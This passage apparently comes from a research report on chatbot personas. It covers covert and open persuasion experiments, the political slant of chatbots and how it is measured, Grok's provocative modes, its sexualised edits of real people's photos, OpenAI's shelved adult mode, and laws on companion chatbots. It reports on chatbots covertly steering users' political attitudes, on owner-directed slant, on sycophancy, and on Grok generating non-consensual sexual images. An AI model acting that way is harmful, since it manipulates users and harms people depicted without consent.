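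Basic income seldom fitted the conversation, so the chatbot brought it up in only about 3.4% of chats, and 40% of the people assigned to this version never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a vote on a basic income. A single conversation in which another chatbot openly argued the case shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

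Users disliked even this restrained effort. They were more likely than people with the unmodified chatbot to think their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or continue using it, by 0.113 standard deviations in each case, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. That average includes users who never saw the argument. If only those who saw it reacted, their willingness must have fallen by roughly twice as much.

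People who had the persuasive version didn't use it measurably less, and they trusted it about as much as other participants trusted theirs. But participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to stay. The experiment therefore shows that covert persuasion makes people say they are less likely to return, but not how many customers a company would lose.

A company that persuaded more openly would probably annoy its users more. The researchers replayed some opening messages with instructions to persuade openly and scored the replies with a program that predicts users' preferences. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. An owner who wants influence would therefore have to choose between a slight effect that annoys some users and a larger one that annoys more. A television owner who gives up viewers to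 promote political views faces a similar trade-off. However, this applies to chatbots that argue against users' views. A chatbot that slants its answers towards what people already believe might not annoy them at all.

### Does using several chatbots make personas matter more?

Companies have to work harder to please users who can easily leave. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in online technology communities and professional networks in late 2025. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months and 53% had used at least three. Respondents said they chose ChatGPT for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers, and Grok for its content policy, though only 35 of them used Grok.

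Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, but one of their results suggests habit matters. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had switched from a competitor. Some of that gap may exist because people who have already left one product are harder to please. But most respondents were technology workers or students who used chatbots daily, so the typical user probably switches less than they do.

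The economist Andrey Fradkin draws a similar distinction in *One LLM to rule them all?*, a podcast with Benzell recorded in May 2025. He studied a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Developers adopted good new models within weeks, and many applications used several models at once. He says ordinary consumers tend to stay with what they already have.

A provocative persona can survive more easily when people use several chatbots. Suppose someone has 20 conversations a week, 17 for work and three for amusement, and one chatbot is better at work while another is funnier. If they use only one, they will choose the one that is better at work for all 20 conversations, but if they use both, the funnier one gets three. A company can then build a business on a persona that few people would want all day, if three conversations a week from each user bring in enough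 money.

Using more than one chatbot also reduces the pressure on the plain chatbot to change. Its maker loses three conversations out of 20, and adding jokes might lose it more of the other 17. The market can then divide by occasion, with the same people using a plain persona in the morning and a provocative one at night.

Users can check a chatbot for sycophancy by comparing it with another. Some of the Reddit users in a study by Noshin and colleagues gave the same work to Claude or Gemini and found that these criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Such a comparison counts against the flattering chatbot only among users who want criticism.

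Companies have most reason to please the users they might lose, and those users may have unusual tastes. A programmer who compares models every week can switch in a minute. Someone who opens the same app out of habit may stay for years with a persona that slightly annoys them, so the company can more safely ignore that annoyance. The August 2025 protests came from a third group, people so attached to one persona that they threatened to leave when it disappeared. OpenAI gave in within days, although few users were still choosing GPT-4o six months later.

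## Are chatbots dividing into political camps?

Most leading chatbots lean moderately to the left, and Grok is the only large one that researchers have clearly seen move right. Two conservative social networks have added their own chatbots. These products would divide the public only if users also chose among them by party, as readers chose newspapers in 1924, and there is little evidence on whether users do.

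### How researchers measure slant

The simplest way to measure a chatbot's politics is to give it a political questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, for example, has 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion, and scores the answers on an economic and a social scale. A questionnaire is easy to repeat, but it forces the chatbot to choose a side, which users rarely do, and the result depends heavily on the questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares 66 models' answers to a Swiss voter questionnaire with their votes on referendum questions. The models' questionnaire answers agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, while their referendum votes agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. The study suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but not the matching policies once they are given the trade-offs and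 counterarguments.

A model's political placement also depends on the comparison group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models alongside members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and ordinary voters. The Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative of the models based on its votes on bills, but among the most liberal based on its answers to a voter survey, which put it well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

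Another method compares vocabulary. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adapted Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper method and found that all 20 chatbot models he tested wrote more like Democrats in Congress than like Republicans. When applied to 48 news outlets, the same word counts agreed well with independent ratings. But phrases that Democrats favour, such as "gun violence", may be more common in everyday English, which would make any plain writer look Democratic. Rozado therefore combined the word counts with questionnaires and with automatic scoring of the models' policy advice and their comments on 290 public figures.

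The political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer instead asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models, without knowing which model had written them. The participants made 180,126 judgments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. These ratings measure perception, so an accurate answer can count as slanted if people dislike the facts.

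The methods agree that most models lean left but disagree about which lean furthest.

| Method | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado's combined ranking of 20 models (1st is the least slanted) | 10th to 17th | From 1st (a small open model) to 20th (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 2nd |
| Ratings by Americans of both parties | Most left-leaning of eight companies | Least slanted | Second most left-leaning |
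| Answers to a voter survey (Aldahoul and colleagues) | GPT-4o among the most liberal | Gemma 27B among the most liberal | Most conservative on average |

The results differ partly because the researchers tested different chatbot versions, and Rozado's are the oldest. The methods also detect different things. For example, a chatbot might say that the death penalty is expensive and that courts have condemned innocent people. This answer uses no partisan phrase and takes no side, but a reader may notice that it leaves out the victims.

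### Did chatbots move when Washington did?

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* examines whether chatbots moved right after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, asking each question three times in fresh conversations, and compared the results with Rozado's from 2024. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama showed no meaningful shift to the right. Grok did, but only on the Political Compass Test. A shorter quiz from Pew Research Center still placed it among "establishment liberals".

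In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day's version named low birth rates. Grok's users can't have changed that much overnight, so this is owner-driven slant, much like the shift at the television stations that Sinclair bought. But changing one answer is easier than changing a chatbot's general lean. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major chatbots in a second round of ratings, which covered models released by late summer 2025.

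A quiz's left-right score can also miss a change in how a chatbot handles politics when the chatbot stops answering. Anthropic made such a change to Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an answer and added some context, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, often refused even after several requests. Gemini refused every time.

### What six models wrote before the Swedish election

People ask chatbots to write things more often than to fill in quizzes. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested six models in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election, giving each model 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and policy briefs, on each of 107 proposals. For each model, the table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of its texts were balanced, and the number on which at least half gave only the arguments in favour.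 The last column shows how closely the model's views on the 107 proposals matched those of the other five, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Mostly balanced texts | Mostly one-sided support | Average correlation with the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

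Support here means agreeing with the proposal as worded, whether it comes from the left or the right. The wording of the prompts also encouraged agreement. For example, one prompt that the researchers class as neutral is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model mostly opposed any proposal, so much of the one-sidedness may come from models following the prompts. When the researchers asked for arguments against a proposal, every model supplied them at least 97% of the time.

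Obedience to the prompt doesn't explain how Grok differed from the other five models. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), the other five averaged 0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 for repealing Sweden's law on gender recognition. Few people would support both, so these models were probably arguing for whatever the prompt proposed. Grok scored −0.46 on the first and 1.92 on the second, the conservative position both times. It was also much more favourable to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, at 1.22 compared with an average of −0.03.

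Even so, Grok wasn't consistently aligned with the right. Its positions were about as close to the centre-left Social Democrats as to the centre-right Moderates. The other five were also closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences in distance were too small to be statistically reliable. The study used one language model to classify all the texts, and the researchers hadn't finished checking its classifications against human judgment.

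### Chatbots with an openly partisan brand

Gab and Truth Social, two conservative social networks, offer chatbots that they present as an answer to liberal bias. In the Brookings test, Gab's Arya landed at the far right of Pew's scale and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. But Arya worked poorly, giving inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions and sometimes scrambling its words, such as "agreeStrongly" for "strongly agree".

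Truth Social's Truth Search is conservative mainly in its sources. It runs on technology from Perplexity, an AI search company, and cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative-leaning. Many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question. Its answers still scored as liberal on both quizzes.

Brookings doesn't report how many people use either product, and neither is among the seven chatbots in Pew's usage survey. Arya's errors suggest one reason a partisan chatbot might struggle. A newspaper can serve a political niche with ordinary reporters, but a small company's chatbot competes with much better models on every question that isn't about politics. A company with a leading model doesn't have this problem, so Grok is a better test of demand for a chatbot with a political identity.

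xAI has also used its model to write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, as a supposedly less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. The pattern depended on ideology more than party. Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most conservative politicians to the right and those of the most liberal to the left. Republicans whose races had attracted spending from Musk's political fund got no extra help, which counts against the simplest theory of an owner promoting his candidates.

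### How OpenAI and Anthropic test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. Each topic has five, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. On immigration, one question complains of "racist border militarization", while another asks why the country doesn't use the military against an invasion. GPT-5 then scores each answer for five faults:

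- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. Angry liberal questions drew more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

To test for political bias, Anthropic makes the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy, and checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) covers 1,350 such pairs, which Claude graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides alike in 97% of them, Grok 4 in 96%, two Claude models in 95% and 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on the same test, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card*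 (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The gain came from requests for persuasion and for funny political stories.

Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and that language models' judgments of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Anthropic responds to the first point that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also notes that models can differ on what counts as fair, since GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

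### Neutrality, a shared lean or a shared test?

A chatbot can score high on Anthropic's test and still have a political lean. It could write equally good essays for and against gun control on request, yet favour gun control when asked an open question. Grok 4 scored 96% a few months after Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major chatbots.

The evidence for a shared lean is stronger. The 66 models in the Swiss study differed less from one another than people within most Swiss parties did. Aldahoul and colleagues tested three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Their answers to the voter survey were mostly near the centre before this training, and all three were close to the average strong Democrat after it. Rozado found a similar shift but warns that untrained models often answer incoherently, which could make them look more centrist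 than they are. If the result holds, similar training could explain the shared lean without any effect from competition.

Chatbots show some signs of moving towards neutrality, but these depend on the task. GPT wrote balanced texts on most of the Swedish proposals, yet GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion with almost everyone who pressed it in Timoneda's audit. Both companies published their tests in autumn 2025, when the Trump administration was demanding neutral AI, so a wish to attract users is only one possible motive.

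AI companies don't yet use the same test for political bias. OpenAI's test marks a model down for stating its own opinions, while Anthropic's main score depends on equal treatment of opposing political views. Anthropic has published its method and wants an industry-wide standard. If its rivals trained their models to pass the same test, their scores would converge even if their answers to open questions didn't.

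### Do Democrats and Republicans use different chatbots?

Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about AI companies. Axios reports that in its 2024 poll with Harris, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, while the gap for Anthropic was 1 point.

These opinions don't follow the slant of the products. Americans of both parties had rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning, yet Republicans think better of the company than Democrats do. The White House is a likelier influence. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some of his supporters, and in the poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. But this explanation doesn't fully account for Anthropic, whose partisan gap stayed small even though the company had angered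 the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

People's opinions of AI companies are also a poor guide to how much they use AI. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant among people with similar education. It reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry, which suggests that Democrats use AI more because of the jobs they do.

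Neither source shows which chatbots each party's supporters use, so we can't tell from them whether the audience is dividing. Supporters of both parties could use AI at the same overall rate even if one party used only Grok and the other only Claude. Pew's survey of use would have included about 400 Grok users, enough to reveal a large difference between the parties if the researchers broke down the answers by party.

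People's stated preferences give companies little reason to split the market along political lines. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. People may call an answer unslanted because they like it, but an experiment partly avoids this problem. When Hall and his colleagues instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the model. Stray and colleagues also found high approval for balanced answers.

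### Would rival slants help users?

Hall sees some merit in companies offering chatbots with different politics, because no single company would then dictate values to everyone. Rozado warns that if most chatbots lean the same way, people may hear fewer perspectives, and those who distrust that lean may come to see chatbots as tools of manipulation. Both also see a risk that people would choose whichever chatbot repeats what they already believe.

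The case for rival slants assumes that people know which slant they are getting, but a chatbot's brand is a poor guide to its slant. A conservative who chose Truth Search for its politics would have received mostly liberal answers with links to conservative outlets. The Americans who rated models did notice slant, but the researchers had asked them to look for it and had shown them answers side by side, whereas someone at home normally sees one answer. Bruinsma and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing suggestions changed people's attitudes, sometimes without their realising it. Published ratings by people of both parties would help users make a more informed choice, though Hall says large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly.

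Slant that nobody notices does less harm if it doesn't persuade anyone. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy with a model and found no measurable change in their views when the model wasn't told to take a side. When it was told to argue for one side, attitudes shifted by more than 10 percentage points compared with the conversations without such instructions. A chatbot whose owner has told it to promote a political side is therefore a greater concern than one with a mild lean left over from training.

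The experiment covers only chatbot users. A Swedish politician who asked Grok for a speech about making teachers report undocumented migrants would usually have received one in favour, and its audience would not have chosen the chatbot that wrote it.

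## What has a provocative persona brought Grok, and why did OpenAI drop its adult mode?

Grok's provocative features have won it attention and a lot of sexual use, but few Americans pay for it, and authorities in several countries have investigated its maker. OpenAI announced a mode for adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, then suspended it after staff, advisers and investors objected. By the reasoning in Steiner's radio model, a newcomer has more to gain from provocation than the market leader. The two companies' choices fit that pattern, but they could also reflect differences in who controls the companies and who their customers are.

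### How xAI made Grok provocative

xAI announced Grok in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, reports that the company promised a bot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions" most other systems rejected. xAI had trained the model for only two months and conceded that GPT-4 was better. A distinctive manner gave people a reason to try a weaker product.

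xAI later added features that went further. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* describes "Unhinged" as a combative personality setting for voice conversations, so it mainly changes tone. "Spicy" changes permissiveness, because it lets people generate sexual images and videos. Grok's animated companions change both. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media for families, found that they engage in explicit erotic roleplay. Users reach new "relationship levels" and keep up "streaks" to unlock special clothing, and the app sends notifications inviting them to continue a sexual scene. Even the companions meant for teenagers sometimes slipped into the adult characters' voices and explicit content after long use.

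The motive seems to have been at least partly commercial. According to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to Grok. Former employees told the newspaper that xAI released the companions and loosened its sexual limits as part of a push for popularity, and ignored internal warnings about the legal and ethical risks. The study of Twitter's ranked feed found that time spent is a poor guide to what people want, and notifications and streaks can increase it without making the conversations better.

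xAI blamed its system prompt for the antisemitic posts that Grok produced in July 2025. Musk's explanation, in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, was that Grok had been too eager to please and that users had manipulated it. Both explanations can be true, since a prompt that permits offence does more damage when the model also goes along with whatever users want. A chatbot can therefore become more offensive to outsiders by becoming more obliging to its users.

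### Sexualised images of real people

On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in Grok's image editing surged. People used it to put women, and sometimes children, into underwear or degrading poses, and many of the images appeared publicly on X. Satter, Wang and Dastin (2026), reporting for Reuters, cite one research group's estimate of about three million sexualised images. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors.

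xAI said in January that it had added measures to block sexualised images of real people. These slowed the flow but didn't stop it. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced such images after users had warned it that the people shown didn't consent, and NBC News found more in April. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a further batch in June, which disappeared from Grok's website only after journalists had asked about it.

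Allowing erotic roleplay and allowing edited photographs are both permissive, but they can harm different people. Any harm from roleplay falls mostly on the user, who can stop. An edited photograph harms someone who may never have used Grok, while the person who made it gets what they asked for. Competition for users gives a company no reason to prevent that harm.

### How much use the provocation brought

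SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and then had to publish figures because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the June version of its filing with the US securities regulator. IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'* (2026) adds estimates from two research firms, AppMagic and Recon Analytics.

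| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of Grok's AI features, worldwide (SpaceX) | 89 million, December 2025 | 117 million, March 2026 |
| Downloads of the Grok app (AppMagic) | More than 20 million, January 2026 | 8.3 million, April 2026 |
| US AI users who pay for Grok (Recon Analytics) | – | 0.174%, second quarter of 2026 |

Monthly users rose by almost a third in the quarter that began with the image scandal. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on January 6 that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in X's history, though he didn't mention the images. The growth could have had causes other than the scandal.

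The surge in downloads didn't last. In April, far fewer people were installing Grok for the first time, though its total number of users could still have been growing. xAI had restricted the image tools in the meantime, which could have put some people off. The novelty may also have worn off, as it did for Upworthy's headlines. SpaceX says that downloads of any AI app rise and fall with rivals' releases and changes in users' habits.

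The best-known figure for Grok's sexual use comes from a June 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site. In it, two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult roleplay or similar activity (quoted in Gruber, 2026). This is not a published measurement, and "traffic" could mean requests, data or time. Even if the employees were right, most people who use Grok may not use it for sex, because a few heavy users could account for most of the traffic. For example, if one user in ten made 60 erotic images a day and the other nine asked five ordinary questions each, sexual requests would make up 57% of the total.

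The estimate suggests that a minority uses Grok heavily, the kind of audience Wildman and Owen expected direct payment to serve. xAI has put some of Grok's sexual features behind a paywall. Yet only about 0.17% of AI users in the Recon Analytics survey paid for Grok, whereas Ipsos found that 4% of all American adults paid for ChatGPT. The Recon survey may have missed people who get Grok through a paid X subscription, and it excludes other countries, but those omissions would have to be very large for Grok to match ChatGPT. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the share who pay as essentially flat.

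### What it has cost

In its filing, SpaceX names the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as risks. It warns that they could produce explicit or exploitative images, invite lawsuits and investigations, and cause "user or advertiser backlash". It also says that regulators could shut it out of some markets, as they have before. Satter and colleagues point out that US law requires such warnings and that they help protect a company from later claims, so they aren't forecasts.

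By April 2026, authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere were already investigating the images. Ireland's data protection regulator had opened an inquiry in February into Grok's use of Europeans' personal data, including children's. French prosecutors had summoned Musk for questioning, but he didn't appear.

The financial cost is harder to establish. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, only partly because of complaints about sexualised images. In August 2026 the figure was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). A reserve can shrink because a company has paid claims or expects to pay less, so the fall may not mean that Grok's legal position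 improved. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy cases, patent disputes and arguments over content moderation alongside the Grok images.

Even if the whole $530 million reserve had concerned Grok, it would have equalled only about 8% of the $6.4 billion that SpaceX's AI business lost on its operations in 2025. Legal costs on that scale wouldn't by themselves force xAI to change Grok's persona. But the reserve covers only losses that SpaceX considers probable and can estimate. It leaves out fines from early-stage investigations and the loss of customers who went elsewhere.

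The AI business lost about $3 for every $1 of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but that doesn't measure the cost of provocation either. The business includes X as well as Grok, and SpaceX was spending heavily on data centres, which Grok would have needed whatever its persona.

### Persona, distribution or owner?

Many people come across Grok through X without choosing it. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, and roughly one in five of them used Grok's AI features. SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. Downloads of the separate app are better evidence of choice, but people may download it for its price or abilities rather than its persona.

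Some of the demand for sexual material also has little to do with character. According to Herald Business, a Korean news site, The Information found that a significant share of requests to Grok's coding model concerned pornography or nudity, apparently because that model was cheaper. Those users would probably leave for any equally permissive rival that charged less, so they protect Grok less from price competition than users loyal to a character would.

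Musk's own preferences are hard to separate from commercial strategy. When he said in March 2026 that Grok's image generator should allow whatever an R-rated film allows, he may have been expressing a personal conviction, trying to attract users, or both. SpaceX can afford to act on such a conviction even if it loses money, because its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025.

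xAI's restrictions could help to separate these causes. The company said in January that it would block sexualised images of real people in places where they are illegal. If the blocks worked better in some countries than in others, researchers could compare how much Grok's use changed in each. A larger fall where the blocks were effective would suggest that the images had been attracting users, because X's reach, the quality of the model and Musk's opinions were the same everywhere.

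### Why OpenAI dropped its adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the adult mode that December, postponed it to early 2026, and then suspended it indefinitely in March. Most public information about the reasons comes from the *Financial Times*, whose reporting several other outlets summarise.

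One problem was technical. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to get explicit material reliably from models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. Models trained on sexual text also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. It seems hard to make a chatbot more permissive by a chosen amount, which makes a mildly provocative product riskier than the economic models assume. In those models, a company gets exactly the point it picks on the line.

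OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed adult mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. They feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reports that a senior employee left because of the project.

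The age checks weren't reliable enough either. OpenAI estimates a user's age with software instead of asking everyone for identification. The Decoder says the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, the mode would have been open to as many as 12 million minors. OpenAI replied that its error rate was normal for the industry. Demanding stronger evidence of adulthood would have let fewer minors through, but it would also have turned away more adults and shrunk an already small market.

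Two people told the *Financial Times* that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" in adult mode that didn't justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The Next Web suggests that this may have been the decisive objection. But OpenAI also closed Sora, its video generator, in the same week, and said it wanted to concentrate on productivity tools such as coding assistants. Sora wasn't an erotic product, so OpenAI may have dropped adult mode partly because it was cutting back on consumer experiments in general.

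In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained. In August, OpenAI had begun to introduce a stricter mode for teenagers and to enrol young users automatically, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). That looks like a move in the opposite direction, but it could also prepare for an adult mode, because one of the main objections weakens as OpenAI gets better at recognising teenagers.

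### Did OpenAI imitate xAI?

From the economic models, we would expect an established company to add a provocative option soon after a smaller rival succeeded with one. The dates fit, since OpenAI announced its adult mode three months after xAI released its companions. But Altman attributed the decision to better safety tools. OpenAI had also just faced protests from users who found GPT-5 cold, which could have prompted it to offer more intimacy even without Grok.

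The evidence that Grok's example later deterred OpenAI is better. Engadget links investors' concern to the controversy over Grok's images, although OpenAI had planned erotic conversations, a very different product from edited photographs of real people. A company can learn from a rival's experiment what buyers want and what a market position will cost, though models of product positioning usually assume it already knows both. The demand for Grok's companions may have encouraged OpenAI, and the scandal over Grok's images then showed how damaging an association with sexual material could be.

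The same niche is also worth less to a larger company. To take invented figures, suppose an erotic mode would attract five million new subscribers but drive away 5% of existing ones. A company with two million subscribers would lose 100,000 and more than triple in size. A company with 100 million would lose five million, leaving it with no net gain. A newcomer might therefore choose a persona that the leader would reject, even if both cared only about money. The Next Web notes that smaller companies, under less scrutiny, already sell AI-generated adult material.

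The two companies differ in more than size. OpenAI has more business customers to lose, faces lawsuits over users' deaths, and doesn't have a controlling owner who publicly defends R-rated content. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. Both cases are also known because the companies announced their plans. A company that quietly decided against an adult mode would leave no public record, so restraint may be more common than it appears from the news.

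### Investors, app stores and business customers

Investors could restrain OpenAI because it needed their money and confidence. SpaceX's shareholders have much less power. According to the company's filing, Musk will keep a majority of the votes and control the election of directors, so a shareholder who dislikes Grok's persona can sell but can't outvote him. Gruber doubted that people buying SpaceX shares thought they were investing in pornography. If he is right, the share price could fall when they find out, but Musk could accept that and leave Grok as it is.

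Business customers probably matter more to OpenAI's choice than to xAI's. The Next Web argues that the damage to OpenAI's brand among companies would have outweighed any revenue from erotica. That is plausible, but the argument relies on investors' fears rather than on threats by customers to leave. SpaceX sells versions of Grok to businesses and governments, but concedes that it has few AI customers compared with some competitors. Grok's reputation may have put buyers off, or they may have preferred other models. SpaceX also rents spare computing capacity to Anthropic, whose sales to businesses help pay for the data centres that xAI built.

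Apple and Google could restrain Grok faster than any regulator, because they can remove apps that break their content rules from their stores. Those two companies could cut off most new downloads, whereas dozens of advertisers had to act against Rush Limbaugh before his distributor felt much pressure. In January 2026, US lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove both Grok and X. The threat may have influenced xAI, which tightened its image tools that month, though regulators were also putting pressure on it. Grok evidently stayed available, since people downloaded it more than eight million times in April. Removing X as well would have hurt Musk far more than removing Grok alone, because hundreds of millions of people use X and most of them never use Grok.

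## What can broadcasting teach those who regulate chatbot personas?

Broadcasting is a better guide to protecting children from provocative chatbots than to making chatbots politically balanced. The Fairness Doctrine depended on scarce frequencies and on programmes that anyone could hear, whereas chatbots need no frequencies and their conversations are private. But children use many of the same chatbots as adults, much as they once shared the family television, and several of the new laws focus on children.

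### What the present rules cover

A rule can address slant, manner (tone, sycophancy and permissiveness), the user's age, or disclosure, which usually means telling people they are talking to a machine.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Disclosure, replies about suicide, some protections for known minors |
| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed September 10, 2026; most duties start July 1, 2027 | Age checks, manner towards children |
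| New York's companion law | In force since November 5, 2025 | Disclosure, replies about suicide |
| US order on "woke AI" | Signed July 23, 2025; the guidance expires in December 2027 | Slant, in models the federal government buys |
| EU AI Act | Bans since February 2025, chatbot disclosure since August 2026 | Disclosure, harmful manipulation |
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully in force since February 2024 | Illegal content and wider risks on online platforms and search engines |
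| UK Online Safety Act | Main duties in force since 2025 | Illegal content, age checks for pornography |
| China's measures on humanlike AI | In force since July 15, 2026 | Chatbots' behaviour and content |

Disclosure rules change a persona least. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a company to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it is. New York requires a notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Between notices, the chatbot can be as rude or partisan as its maker likes. Both states also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line.

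California defines a companion chatbot by its ability to give humanlike answers, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as companions.

Adam's Law goes much further on manner. It takes its name from Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him tips, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. CalMatters (2026) publishes the law's text. Companies that admit children will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following to them, among other things:

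- praising or flattering them out of proportion to the context
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be conscious, to have emotions or to be human
- discouraging them from taking breaks

No other American rule in the table deals with flattery. Adults can still have a sycophantic or flirtatious companion.

The new law also deletes SB 243's protections for minors, which include a reminder every three hours to take a break and a limit on sexual images. The deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1, so California appears to have left a six-month gap.

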